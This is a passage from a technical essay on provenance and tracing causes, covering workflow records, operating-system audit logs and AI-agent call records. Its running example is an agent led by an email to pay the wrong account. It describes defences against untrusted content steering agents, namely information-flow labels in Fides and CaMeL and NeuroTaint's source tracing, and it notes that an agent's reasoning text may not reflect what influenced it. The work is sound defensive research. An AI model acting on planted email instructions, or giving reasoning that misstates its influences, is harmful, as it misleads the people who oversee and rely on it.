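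Provenance with a separate record for every data file has been called fine-grained. It is coarse by the standard of Lipstick, because it doesn't show which items in an input file affected which items in an output file. *Towards dimensions and granularity in a unified workflow and data provenance framework* (Auge, Genehr and colleagues, 2024) describes how the literature uses these words in conflicting ways. Some authors use "fine" for the provenance of data and "coarse" for the provenance of workflows. Others use both words for workflows alone, to describe how detailed the record of the process is. One way to measure that detail is to count how many of seven questions, such as who, when and how, a reader can answer from the record. For data, the paper proposes that "fine" should mean tracking individual table rows and "coarse" should mean tracking whole files.

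Readers therefore learn little from hearing that an agent's log is "fine-grained" unless they know what it records in detail. A log with a timestamp for every token records steps in great detail but may contain no links between values.

### Joining the workflow to the machines

A record can also describe the machines that carry out the steps. Workflow software records which tasks ran and in what order, while the software that manages a computing cluster records which machine ran each job and whether it failed. The two often describe the same task in different terms and store their records in different places. *HyProv* (Bountris, Thamsen and Leser, 2025) presents a system that joins the two sets of records.

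HyProv keeps a small central graph that links each task to the tasks it depends on, the machine that ran it, and its times and status. The bulky material, such as log text and memory measurements, stays in the monitoring databases that already hold it. Suppose someone asks which tasks that depend on a given task logged a warning. HyProv finds the dependent tasks in its graph, then searches the log database for warnings from those tasks only. Bountris and colleagues timed three such questions on artificial workflows of different sizes, with three trials of each, and reported these average response times:

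| Question | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines ran the failed tasks? | 6 ms | 15 ms | 124 ms |
| How much processor time did this type of task use? | 12 ms | 20 ms | 116 ms |
| Which dependent tasks logged a warning? | 65 ms | 68 ms | 125 ms |

In the largest workflow, 95% of new events reached the graph within 131 milliseconds, so the graph is useful while a workflow is still running. HyProv used an average of 0.06 processor cores and about 1.5 GiB of memory.

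These figures look much better than Lipstick's, but HyProv records much less. It tracks tasks and machines, not the data items that passed between them. Bountris and colleagues did not compare HyProv with other systems. The overhead also excludes the monitoring databases, which a cluster's operators would have to run and pay for separately. HyProv needs those databases to keep their contents if it is to give full answers later. If the operators delete logs after a month, the graph will still show which machine ran a task, but the text of the warning will be gone.

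If a tool-using agent's check of bank details failed because its machine ran out of memory, the transcript might contain only an error message, but a joined record of this kind could show the cause. The joined record could not show which of two account numbers reached the bank. Operating-system audit logs record even lower-level activity, but that extra detail can make causes harder to find.

### Paying during the run, in storage or at query time

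The systems described so far ran on different workloads, so their overheads are hard to compare. In *Efficient Row-Level Lineage Leveraging Predicate Pushdown*, Lin and Yan (2024) compared several ways to find the input rows behind a chosen output row, using the same 22 standard database queries on 1 GB of data. GProM, an earlier system, runs the original query unchanged and recomputes it with extra provenance information when someone asks. Lin and Yan's system, PredTrace, turns the values in the output row into a search condition and works backwards through the query to the source tables. Where an operation discards a value that this search needs, such as the order number that joined two tables, PredTrace saves an intermediate table.

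| Approach | Average time added to the original query | Average extra storage | Time to trace one output row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GProM, recomputing when asked | None | None | 22 seconds on average, apart from two queries that took over six hours |
| PredTrace with selected tables saved | 35 ms | 4.5 MB | 0.23 seconds on average |
| PredTrace with nothing saved | None | None | About a sixth of GProM's time, but with some irrelevant rows |

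Saving tables during the run adds very little overhead and lets PredTrace answer later questions about 100 times faster. Without the saved tables, PredTrace still finds every relevant row, but it also returns irrelevant ones, with an average false-positive rate of 6.6%. An investigator could probably work with that list, since it omits no real source.

The choice of what to save can matter more than the amount. For one query, a simple version of PredTrace saved a 5.2 GB table, while an improved version saved a different table of only 744 KB. Using the smaller table cut the tracing time from 100 seconds to 0.4 seconds. A designer who understands the steps well enough to pick the right intermediate result can reduce both storage and tracing time.

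Other ways of reducing the overhead of recording depend on assumptions that often don't hold for agents. *Smoke* (2018) describes a database engine that can skip recording links when the questions are known in advance. This suits a dashboard with a fixed set of charts, but an accident tends to raise questions that nobody planned for. *Compression and In-Situ Query Processing for Fine-Grained Array Lineage* (2024) reports that the links can take up more space than the data. It presents a method that compresses them to about 0.3% of their original size when an operation has a simple spatial pattern, such as each output cell depending on the input cell in the same position. There is no reason to expect such a pattern in how a model's reply depends on its input.

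Another option is to reconstruct provenance afterwards from ordinary logs. Auge, Holitschke and Klettke (2026), in *ProvCards*, note that this requires fewer changes to the workflow than capturing provenance directly, but the result can only be as complete as the logs. They implemented and tested only direct capture, and still list the trade-off between detail and overhead as a challenge for the field.

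A system can store the results of some steps and recompute others. *A Survey on Array Storage, Query Languages, and Systems* (2013) describes SubZero, a prototype that compares the overhead of different strategies for each operation in a workflow, including rerunning the operation on request. An agent pipeline could divide its steps in a similar way, though reliability would matter more than overhead. The pipeline has to store model outputs and the results of outside tools, because a rerun may not reproduce them. Ordinary software then fills in templates, extracts amounts and applies the payment rule, and anyone with the right version of the code can repeat those steps exactly.

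The same applies to the exact input of a model call if the developer's own code assembled it from stored pieces by a fixed procedure. If Anthropic's servers do the compaction, rerunning that code is not enough. The developer also has to save the summary and know exactly what the servers removed.

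## Operating-system audit logs: when more events blur the cause

An operating system can record what every program does without any help from the programs. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. An audit log lists these calls with their times. Security investigators use it to work out how an attacker got in, often long after the break-in. They know less about each step than the users of a scientific workflow do. The log shows that a browser read from a network connection and later wrote a file, but usually not what the data was or what the browser did with it. In a survey of how security systems use provenance, Alam and Wang (2021) add that such records are hard to interpret because system calls are much lower-level than the tasks a user would recognise.

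### Tracing back from a file

Investigators turn the log into a graph of processes (running programs), files and network connections. Each system call adds a link in the direction the data moved. Reading a file links the file to the process, writing links the process to the file, and starting a program links the parent process to the new one. Rao (2024), in *After the Breach*, names BackTracker as perhaps the earliest system to automate an investigation on such a graph. The search works backward from a suspicious file to the process that wrote it, then to everything that process had read before writing it, and so on to a likely point of entry. A forward search from the point of entry finds what else the attack may have affected.

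Event times rule out some candidate causes. *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis* (Hossain, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a process that reads from a.com, saves a file, and then reads from b.com. A search back from the file leads to a.com but not to b.com, because the process contacted b.com only after it saved the file.

Timestamps help much less when a program has been running for hours. Suppose a browser reads 500 inputs and then writes 200 files. The log has only 700 events, but if the graph links every output to every earlier input, there are 500 × 200 = 100,000 possible dependencies. Someone investigating the last file has 500 candidate sources, and probably only a few of them matter. This growth in possible causes is called dependency explosion. Each new page the user visits adds a candidate source for every file the browser saves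 afterwards, so the cause gets harder to identify as the log grows. According to *HADES* (2024), the same thing happens between machines if a graph links them merely because they connected to each other.

### BEEP: dividing a process into units

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, staged an attack on a user who kept an email program and the Firefox browser open. In 29 minutes, the user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. The user clicked a malicious link in one of the emails, and Firefox downloaded a program that opened a back door into the computer. An administrator who later notices the strange program can use the ordinary Linux audit log to trace it to Firefox, but the log connects Firefox to 225 network connections, any of which could have supplied the file.

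Picking the connection that Firefox used just before it wrote the file would wrongly point to Google. Firefox had queued the write for another part of the program to carry out, and it used 21 harmless connections in the meantime. An earlier system, TASER, divides a process at each network read. It cut the graph from 354 links to 145, but it also removed links that the administrator needed to trace back to the malicious email.

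Lee and colleagues' system, BEEP, uses the structure of the program instead. Programs that run for a long time tend to spend it in a loop, waiting for an event, handling it and waiting again. Lee and colleagues examined 94 such programs, from web servers to text editors, and found a loop of this kind in all of them. BEEP treats each pass through the loop as a unit, and works as follows:

1. In training, someone runs the program on typical tasks while BEEP identifies the loops that handle inputs or produce outputs.
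2. BEEP also identifies the instructions through which one unit hands work to another. In the Apache web server, for example, one unit puts a request in a queue and another picks it up.
3. It modifies the program to make a log entry whenever a unit starts or hands over work.
4. In an investigation, the backward search links an output only to inputs of the same unit, or of units that handed work to it.

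The second step requires judging which links matter. Apache's units also write to a shared buffer of log messages, and each write first reads what the previous unit left there. Following those links would connect every request to every later one and bring the explosion back. BEEP therefore ignores memory that all units share and follows only objects that belong to a particular task.

| Investigation | Links in the ordinary audit graph | Links with BEEP |
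|---|---|---|
| From the back door to the malicious email | 354 | 23 |
| From a break-in forward to the damage | 2,135 | 4 |
| From secret files to the person who took one | 51 | 6 |
| Average for 100 randomly chosen files | 786 | 67 |

In the third case, an employee opened three secret files in the text editor Vim, copied text from one of them into a web page, and downloaded the page at home. In the ordinary graph, any of the three files could have been the source and any of 38 connections could have been the download. BEEP identified the file and the connection by linking the unit that copied the text to the unit that pasted it.

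BEEP slowed the tested programs by less than 1.4%. It made their logs about 12% larger on average, although Firefox's grew by 37%. Training took 10 to 200 times the normal running time, but each program needs it only once.

The evidence for BEEP's accuracy comes from the three staged attacks, where Lee and colleagues knew the true path and could check that the graph contained it. For the 100 random files, they compared only graph sizes, which can't show whether BEEP dropped a real cause. They accept that their method of finding units could in theory miss some. BEEP also makes no difference where no process runs for long. In the second case, for example, tracing the break-in backwards through the ordinary log gave a short and correct answer.

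### Where the boundaries come from

Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2017), in *MPI*, found a case where BEEP dropped a link. Nobody had used Firefox's Back button during training, and the chain of causes broke at a page where the user had gone back. They also argue that BEEP's units, each one pass through a loop, are often too small to mean anything to an investigator. Transmission, a file-sharing program, runs its loop about once a second, so downloading one file can produce thousands of units.

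In MPI, a developer marks the parts of the source code that represent a task, such as a browser tab, a connection or an open document. MPI then finds where the program switches between tasks and adds log entries there. Firefox, which has about 8 million lines of code, needed 36 marks. Across 13 attacks, MPI found the root cause every time and produced a quarter as many units as BEEP on average. It increased Firefox's log size by 18%, compared with 42% for BEEP in the same test.

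A developer can mark several kinds of task at once, and the investigator can choose between them afterwards. In one example, the administrator of a file server accidentally gave many users access to classified files. The graph had 962 nodes with one unit per command (as in BEEP), 224 with one per connection, and 78 with one per user. The per-user graph is the quickest way to see who downloaded what. But if a thief had been using a user's password, that graph would mix the thief's downloads with the user's, and the investigator would need the per-connection graph to separate them.

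MPI requires the source code and someone who understands it well enough to mark it, although *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) later worked on automating the marking. *ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) leaves the programs unchanged and recognises boundaries from patterns in the system calls. The email program Thunderbird, for instance, keeps all emails in one file and reads each from a different position. ProPatrol treats such a read as the start of work on that email, and assigns every later system call to it until the user opens another. It found the root cause in all five attacks the researchers staged, with an average overhead of 1.1%.

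This approach works only for programs that already keep their tasks separate, and it assumes that only one task is active at a time. That assumption is reasonable for a person reading email, since the link they click is normally in the email on the screen.

### Smaller logs and what they lose

Even without unit boundaries, audit logs are large. Rao cites 50 GB a day for a group of 100 computers. *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) reports that organisations often delete logs after a few days, and that a simple backward search of the logs they keep can take days. *FAuST* (Inam, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) says that organisations quickly discard fine-grained logs, if they capture them at all. Yet *DEHYDRATOR* (Ying, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry estimate that intruders go undetected for more than 188 days on average.

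Researchers have therefore looked for unnecessary events to remove from logs. Michael and colleagues rebuilt four methods for doing this and measured how much each reduced one large set of logs. They then staged six attacks and counted how many events carrying a new flow of information each method kept.

| Method | What it removes | Reduction in log size | Information-flow events kept |
|---|---|---|---|
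| Causality-preserving reduction | Repeated reads or writes that add no new flow of information | 23% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | Events about things that no longer exist and left no lasting effect | 38% | At least 91% |
| Full dependence preservation | Events that neither a backward nor a forward search needs | 85% | 6–17% in the two worst cases |
| Source dependence preservation | Events that a backward search does not need | 91% | 6–17% in the two worst cases |

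Hossain and colleagues developed the last two methods and proved that these preserve the answers to backward searches. Both results can be true, because the proof concerns which files, processes and connections a search reaches, while Michael and colleagues counted events. Suppose a process reads file F, writes file G, reads F again and writes G again. The reduced log can merge the two reads into one and the two writes into one. A search back from G still leads to F, but the investigator can no longer tell how many reads there were or which write followed which read. Ying and colleagues point out that detecting ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, depends heavily on such individual reads and writes.

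Garbage collection can also lose answers to backward searches. It keeps the history of things that still exist, and Michael and colleagues warn that it may delete the record of a long-closed network connection that an attacker used to send out stolen data. The dissertation *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay* reports that garbage collection cut logs by a factor of about ten without harming investigations. Hossain and colleagues explain that savings of this size depend on BEEP's unit boundaries, which most computers don't have.

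None of these methods solves dependency explosion. A method that preserves every answer the full log would give also preserves the false ones, so the smaller log still contains all 500 of the browser's candidate sources.

Ying and colleagues consider all such pruning too risky. Their system, Dehydrator, keeps every link but stores the links more compactly. It replaces long identifiers with short numbers and groups the links that lead into the same item. It then trains a small neural network to reproduce the resulting table, and stores corrections for the network's mistakes. Across seven datasets, Dehydrator cut average storage by about 85%, from 1,599 MB to 247 MB, while the graph database Neo4j needed 1,770 MB. But Dehydrator was much slower than Neo4j, taking an average of 53 minutes to store a dataset instead of 21 seconds, and 32 seconds to run a search instead of 5.

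The neural network is there to answer queries, and it takes up extra space. On five of the datasets, the encoding alone reduced the average size to 76 MB, and adding the network and its corrections raised it to 192 MB. Dehydrator is lossless only relative to the 1,599 MB table, which holds each link's source, destination, time and type of operation. The raw logs averaged 39 GB, and most of their other details were gone before the compression began. Backward searches remain complete, but investigators may be unable to recover the exact command that someone typed.

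The exact inputs to an agent's model calls are also repetitive. If each of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, the inputs total about 5 million tokens, but only 100,000 are new. A developer can store each addition once and lose nothing, as long as the record also covers any compaction.

### Is a long context like an undivided process?

An operating-system log of the payment agent would be little help in tracing the cause of the wrong payment, because it would show one long-running process exchanging data with the mail server, the supplier register, the model's provider and the bank. Such a log is more useful when an agent runs scripts, since a script can change files without printing anything that reaches the transcript.

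Dependency explosion also occurs in agent transcripts. If an agent makes 60 tool calls one after another in a single context, each call could depend on the results of all the earlier ones, which gives 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 possible dependencies. An investigator might adapt BEEP's approach by dividing the run by task, with one unit for each invoice, and looking for the cause of a wrong payment only within that invoice's unit.

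This could easily exclude the real cause. Suppose the email about invoice 3 says that the supplier and its sister companies now share a bank account, and the agent later pays invoice 7, from one of those companies, into that account. The unit for invoice 7 contains no record of the change. ProPatrol's rule would do no better, because it would assign the payment to whichever email the agent had opened last.

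BEEP's boundaries work because ordinary programs mostly don't read data in memory that belongs to other tasks. While Firefox handles one page, for example, data from other pages stays in memory, and BEEP can record the places where the code does read it. A language model, by contrast, processes its entire context on every call. A log of what the model read while paying invoice 7 would therefore include the email about invoice 3. The email may have had no effect on the payment, but drawing a boundary in the log afterwards can't establish that. Nor can an investigator dismiss the older text as housekeeping, as BEEP does with Apache's message buffer.

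The analogy holds better if the developer gives each invoice a fresh context. The email about invoice 3 can then affect invoice 7 only through something passed between contexts, such as a memory note, a shared file or a message, and the software can log each of these as BEEP logs Apache's queue. The checking agent in the original payment run is already such a unit, because it received only the summary. But the model that wrote the summary had the whole earlier conversation in its input, so an investigator who traces the summary back one step again faces many possible causes.

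Separate contexts may also make the agent worse at its job. An agent that sees one invoice at a time can't notice that three unrelated suppliers have all switched to the same bank account, a strong sign of fraud. A developer should probably not divide the work this way just to make the log easier to search.

Agent records usually include contents, which gives them one advantage over audit logs. Lee and colleagues considered comparing the text of the secret files with the web pages, but logging that much data is impractical for an audit system, and a thief could encode the text. An investigator with an agent's call record can search all 60 tool results for the account number and may find it in only one. That search, or a value record, could show where the number came from, but not why the agent used it instead of the one in the supplier register.

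## PROV-AGENT: recording prompts, model calls and tool calls together

An agent's call record usually covers only the agent's own steps. If one of its tools starts a simulation on another computer, or a later program uses its answer, those events go into a separate log. Souza and colleagues, at the US national laboratories Oak Ridge and Argonne, designed PROV-AGENT to record the agent's steps and the ordinary computing around them in one graph. It adds classes for AI agents to W3C's entities, activities and agents, and takes some of its terms from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

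### The classes and their links

| Class | Kind in PROV | What it records | In the payment run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The AI agent responsible for a step | The paying agent |
| AgentTool | Activity | One execution of a tool | The payment |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model | The call that requested the payment |
| AIModel | Entity | The model's name, provider and settings | The model behind the paying agent |
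| Prompt | Entity | The text that goes to the model | The instructions and the summary |
| ResponseData | Entity | The text that comes back | The payment request |
| Task | Activity | A step of ordinary software | An accounting program booking the payment |
| DomainData | Entity | Data that steps use or produce | The email, the register entry and the transfer |

PROV-AGENT records the prompt and model that each model invocation used and the response it generated, and attributes the response to the agent. It also links each tool execution to the agent that ran it and to every model invocation it relied on. The link to model invocations is PROV's *was informed by* relation, which means that something passed from one activity to another but doesn't specify what.

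Ordinary tasks and the agent's tools both use and generate DomainData. An investigator can therefore trace data backward from one agent, through a simulation or an accounting program, to the work of another agent. Tasks also generate records of which machine ran them and how hard it was working, so the graph contains some of the same information as HyProv. A DomainData record typically holds parameters and pointers to files, not the files themselves. As with the government data behind Betty's chart, the investigator can read the files only if somebody has kept them.

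### How Flowcept captures a run

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT on Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. To record a tool, the developer adds one line, called a decorator, above the tool's code. Each time the tool runs, Flowcept saves its inputs and outputs and links the execution to the agent. To record model calls, the developer sends them through a wrapper, which is software that passes each prompt to the model. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings.

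In the PROV-AGENT paper's example, the model call takes place inside a tool, which builds a prompt from some scores, calls GPT-4o and returns a decision. In the payment agent, the model replies first and the tool runs because of that reply. The same *was informed by* link covers both cases.

The wrapper saves the prompt, so it produces close to a full-input record. The record is incomplete if the provider changes the input after it leaves the developer's program, as Anthropic's servers do when they handle compaction. A model call that bypasses the wrapper leaves no record. For each agent, the first version stores only a name and identifier, although the design has room for model and tool versions. An investigator would have to look elsewhere to find out whether someone had altered the payment tool that week.

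*LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes where the data goes next and prints a sample record of a task that calculated the energy needed to break one bond in a molecule. The record lists the starting values and the two fragments of the molecule under "used", and the result under "generated". It also gives the start and end times, 57 milliseconds apart, the supercomputer node and the processor load. Flowcept holds such records in memory and sends them in batches to a central hub, and another service writes them to a database. This reduces interference with the scientific work, but if a program crashes, its last unsent records might be lost, and those could be the ones an investigator needs. Users can query the database in plain language through a chat agent. The paper tests how well several models handle such queries, but not whether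 their answers identify the correct cause of harm.

### Tracing one bad layer

PROV-AGENT's own demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge, which builds a part layer by layer. The planned workflow repeats four steps for each layer:

1. Sensors on the printer record the state of the layer.
2. A physics model on a supercomputer uses the sensor data to predict what different control decisions would do to the coming layers.
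3. An evaluation program scores the options.
4. The agent gives GPT-4o the scores and other material, such as its earlier decisions and the user's guidance, and chooses an option.

If the agent makes a surprising choice at layer 2, an investigator can follow the graph from that decision to the tool execution that produced it, then to the scores and predictions for layer 2 and the decision for layer 1. The graph also leads to the model invocation, where the investigator can read the prompt and response. If the prompt gives option A the best score but the response picks option B because "B scored highest", the model misread its input. If the response followed the scores correctly, the investigator can trace them back through the evaluation and the physics model to the sensor data, which may contain a faulty reading. If the scores are also correct, an odd decision at layer 1 may have influenced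 the one at layer 2.

A forward search from the faulty decision, which is meant to find the other layers it affected, returns every later layer in this workflow because each decision used the one before it. A backward search from layer 1,000 likewise returns 999 earlier decisions, with their prompts and sensor data. This is dependency explosion again, and Souza and colleagues expect typical prints to have up to thousands of layers. Here the contents of the records help more than the links, since someone can read the prompts and stop at the first one that looks wrong.

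Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran their queries on a workflow that imitated the planned one. They showed that the graph contains a path for each of five kinds of question, such as what led to a decision and what it later influenced. They did not report how much the capture slowed the workflow or how much storage it used. They also did not plant known errors to see whether investigators blamed the right step, or compare the graph with a plain log. Their queries about errors start from a decision that someone has already recognised as faulty. The demonstration supports the claim that investigators can ask these questions, but gives no evidence of how often they would reach the right answer.

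### Which part of the prompt mattered?

For the payment run, the graph would link the payment to the model invocation that requested it, and the invocation to its prompt. Every part of the prompt would have the same connection to the payment, even parts that set the tone of the agent's replies or had no effect, so the graph would not show which part determined the account number.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) raises a similar problem for any workflow in which a model chooses the next step. A record that task B followed task A does not explain why the model chose B over C. The paper asks for a record of at least the model version, the state of its input, the decision rule or threshold, and the resulting branch. This works for a model that scores chemical compounds and forwards those scoring above 0.8, but a language model that picks an account number has no such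 threshold to record.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, records the chain from a model call through its tools to their effects. It describes these links as structural and does not claim that the meaning of one record caused another. It also lists any expected evidence that is missing, which PROV-AGENT's graph does not appear to do.

### Observed, inferred and declared links

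The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, by Wang and colleagues, explains why better logging would not fill this gap. It defines nine relations and states, for each, whether running software can observe it, someone has to infer it, or the agent has to declare it.

| Relation | Example from the payment run | Origin of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The checking agent's model call received the summary | Observed by the software |
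| Generate | Compaction produced the summary | Observed by the software |
| Update | A memory note replaced an older note on the supplier | Observed if the store keeps versions, otherwise inferred |
| Trigger | The payment request caused the check to happen | Observed if the software starts checks automatically, inferred if a model chose to ask for one |
| Depend-on | The payment would have gone elsewhere if the email had been different | Always inferred |
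| Derive | The account number in the summary came from the email | Inferred or declared |
| Support | The register entry justifies paying the account it lists | Inferred or declared |
| Contradict | The email and the register give different accounts | Inferred or declared |
| Invalidate | The supplier confirms it never changed banks, so nobody should rely on the summary's account number | Inferred or declared |

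Dependence always has to be inferred because, like the but-for test, it concerns what would have happened in a different run, and a log describes only the payment that did happen. If a model call receives ten documents, the software can correctly record ten *use* links, but perhaps only one document affected the output. Finding out which one requires replay or information-flow tracking.

*Trigger* has an exception. When ordinary code is written to retry after an error, the retry would not have happened without the error, so the software can log the link directly. This doesn't hold when a model decides to try again, because it might have done so without the error.

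The distinction matters when assigning blame. A log can establish that the checking agent wrote an approval, but the claim that the money left because of that approval is about dependence, so Wang and colleagues would want it labelled as an inference and tested. They treat an agent's reasoning text like a citation, as something the model produced that may not describe what influenced the output. An agent can cite a document it never used or act on a memory it never mentions.

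PROV-AGENT records links while the workflow runs, whereas *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs provenance afterwards from raw logs. Reconstruction works on agents that nobody prepared for recording, but some of its links will be guesses, so two graphs with identical links can deserve different amounts of trust. Wang and colleagues found no agent observability or provenance system, including PROV-AGENT, with reported protection against later changes to the record, which is a problem if the company under investigation also holds the log.

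### Labels that follow a value

Value-level tracking tries to record the missing link between an argument and its source. The software attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as the data moves. The method comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security concerned with limiting which data may influence which actions, but an investigator can use the same labels to trace an argument to its source.

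*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels combine. A label can be the set of people who might have written a document. If A, B and C can edit one document and B, C and D can edit another, text that draws on both gets the label {A, B, C, D}. Labels stay fairly precise in ordinary code, because a copy of one value needs only that value's label.

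With a language model, the labels spread to everything. Suppose the model reads a register entry labelled {register} and an email labelled {email}, and replies with an account number. No rule describes what the model did with its input, so the software has to label the reply {register, email}, even if the model copied the number from the register. The reply becomes part of the next input and passes on both labels. After 20 tool calls, every argument carries the labels of everything the agent has read, and the labels are no more useful than PROV-AGENT's link to the whole prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem whose only current answer is to give the output all the labels of the input.

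Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, limits the spread by keeping some data away from the model that plans the work. In the payment case, it would work roughly like this:

1. The mail tool returns an email, and Fides labels its body "untrusted".
2. The conversation so far contains only trusted data, so Fides stores the body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
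3. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no access to tools, to extract the account number from that variable. Fides stores the answer in a new variable with the label "untrusted".
4. The planning model requests a payment and gives the new variable's name as the account.
5. Fides replaces the name with the number just before the payment tool runs.

The amount and the account in the payment call can now have different labels. If Fides logs the variable names, an investigator can also see that the account number came from the email body through the extraction. If the planning model had used the register, the log would show the register's variable in the same place. The labels still merge if the separate model receives the email and the register entry together.

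Some tasks require the planning model to look at the data before choosing the next step. It can open a variable, which gives the rest of the conversation that variable's label. Or it can ask the separate model a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The planning model then sees only yes or no, which limits the email's influence on its later choices to one bit of information.

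Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on 97 tasks in four simulated settings. In half the conditions, the software blocked any tool call whose labels broke the security policy. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over five runs when nobody had tampered with the data.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no refusals | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
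| Ordinary agent, with refusals | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, no refusals | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| Fides, with refusals | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The ordinary agent's fall from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking shows roughly how far labels spread, because after one untrusted item, all its later calls counted as untrusted. Fides lost much less when the refusals began, but hiding data made the agent worse at its job. Without refusals, it averaged 61% across the four settings, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent. GPT-4o sometimes confused the variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides's average lead under refusals grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

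None of these figures measures how accurately Fides traces an argument. The tests used labels for trust and for permitted readers, so a label could show that an account number came from an untrusted field, but not which email contained it. To use the labels in investigations, a company would need to add source identifiers to them.

CaMeL (2025) takes a related approach. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), it separates planning from data processing and runs the plan through an interpreter, a program that executes instructions one at a time. The interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks the policy at each tool call. If the plan takes an account number from the register and passes it to the payment tool, the interpreter can record that exact path. This separation suits tasks where the sequence of steps doesn't depend on the contents of the data.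 Costa and colleagues found that it does in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, but in 10% or fewer of the others.

These designs suggest an exception to the rule that dependence is always inferred. When Fides puts a variable's contents into a payment call, ordinary code copies them, so a different number in the variable would, by construction, have produced a different payment. Dependence is also built in when a retry is automatic. Wang and colleagues count information-flow tracking among the ways of inferring dependence, so the disagreement may be partly about terminology. But such a link is much stronger evidence than someone's judgment after reading a transcript. Their rule does hold for the planning model's own choice, because the log shows that the model passed the email's variable instead of the register's, but not why.

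Software can also rule out an input's influence with certainty if the model never received that input. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that uses this fact. The method estimates which messages influenced a reply, then has the model write the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply needs only those messages' labels, even if the estimate was wrong about the original reply.

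### Estimating the source after the run

Most agents don't pass data through variables, so investigators often have to estimate links from an ordinary record. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which estimates links between untrusted sources and consequential tool calls. It needs the prompts, reasoning text, tool calls and memory operations. When the agent writes something to memory, NeuroTaint saves the source labels with it, so a link can carry over to another session days later.

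For each consequential call, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with every source that could have reached them. It looks first for a unique marker that it added to the source text during the run, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning, both in the whole document and in smaller pieces. If it finds no match, the source may still have influenced the call without its content appearing in the arguments. For example, an email saying that a supplier is about to stop deliveries might cause the agent to pay early. NeuroTaint therefore gives a language model the agent's history with the source replaced by neutral text, and has the model judge whether the agent would still have made the same call.

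The model predicts the result of a rerun without actually performing one, and it generates its own confidence score. NeuroTaint also replaces sources one at a time, so it has the same problem as in the example of the two approvers. If two emails each gave the agent enough reason to pay early, it would still pay early with either one removed.

The test for shared wording may not work well for account numbers. It finds the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by that of the shorter text. A score of 0.15 or higher counts as a match. If the test compares individual characters, a 22-character German account number would match any source that contains four of its characters in the same order, so both the register entry and the email would probably match. An exact search for the whole number would be more useful.

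Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios were designed so that a source would influence a later action.

| | NeuroTaint | Fides |
|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| F1 score, which combines both kinds of error | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The comparison probably makes NeuroTaint look better than it is. Its developers wrote the benchmark around the kinds of influence it looks for, and they used Fides, which is designed to block actions during a run, as a detector of influence. Fides flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. The correct answers are also based on what each scenario was supposed to produce rather than on what the agent did. When Cai and colleagues replaced the GPT-4.1 mini agent with Claude Opus 4.6, the share of influences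 found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They suggest that the stronger model often didn't take the action, which would leave no influence to find.

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved content that the agent had reworded repeatedly or retrieved from memory. Most of its false alarms came from arguments on the same topic as a source, or from facts that the model could have known already. Both situations are common in office work, where several documents concern the same supplier. The audit was fast, taking about a quarter of a second per unit of execution.

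Another approach examines the model's internal computation. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much a passage influenced the output by measuring how far small changes to the passage would shift the model's predictions. This fails when the predictions are nearly certain. An agent copying an account number may predict every digit with near certainty, so small changes to the passage barely shift its predictions, even though the number came entirely from that passage.

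In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words as it produces each new one. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention. But a model can attend heavily to an input it doesn't use, or only slightly to one that decides the answer, so their system learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. In tests on inputs that appeared three times in a prompt, it separated the real source from an unrelated passage at least 99% of the time. Removing one copy and measuring the change did so only 54% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

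The Sightline data also shows how often the all-inputs assumption is wrong for a single model call. In prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source projects, 12% to 14% of the inputs never reached the output. Sightline removed 44% to 66% of these false links, depending on the model, and lost about 1% of the real ones. It would therefore rule out roughly six to nine of every 100 inputs, a modest gain for an investigator. This suggests that most of the links the labels record in a single call are real. However, these prompts were short templates with a few slots for data. A long agent transcript probably contains far more material that the model ignored, and in one test with an agent, Sightline removed about half of the unnecessary labels.

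"Reached the output" is also a looser standard than the but-for test. Three language models read each prompt and output and judged whether the output visibly reflected the input. The prompts came from real programs, but another model filled in plausible values because Xu and colleagues could not record real ones at that scale.

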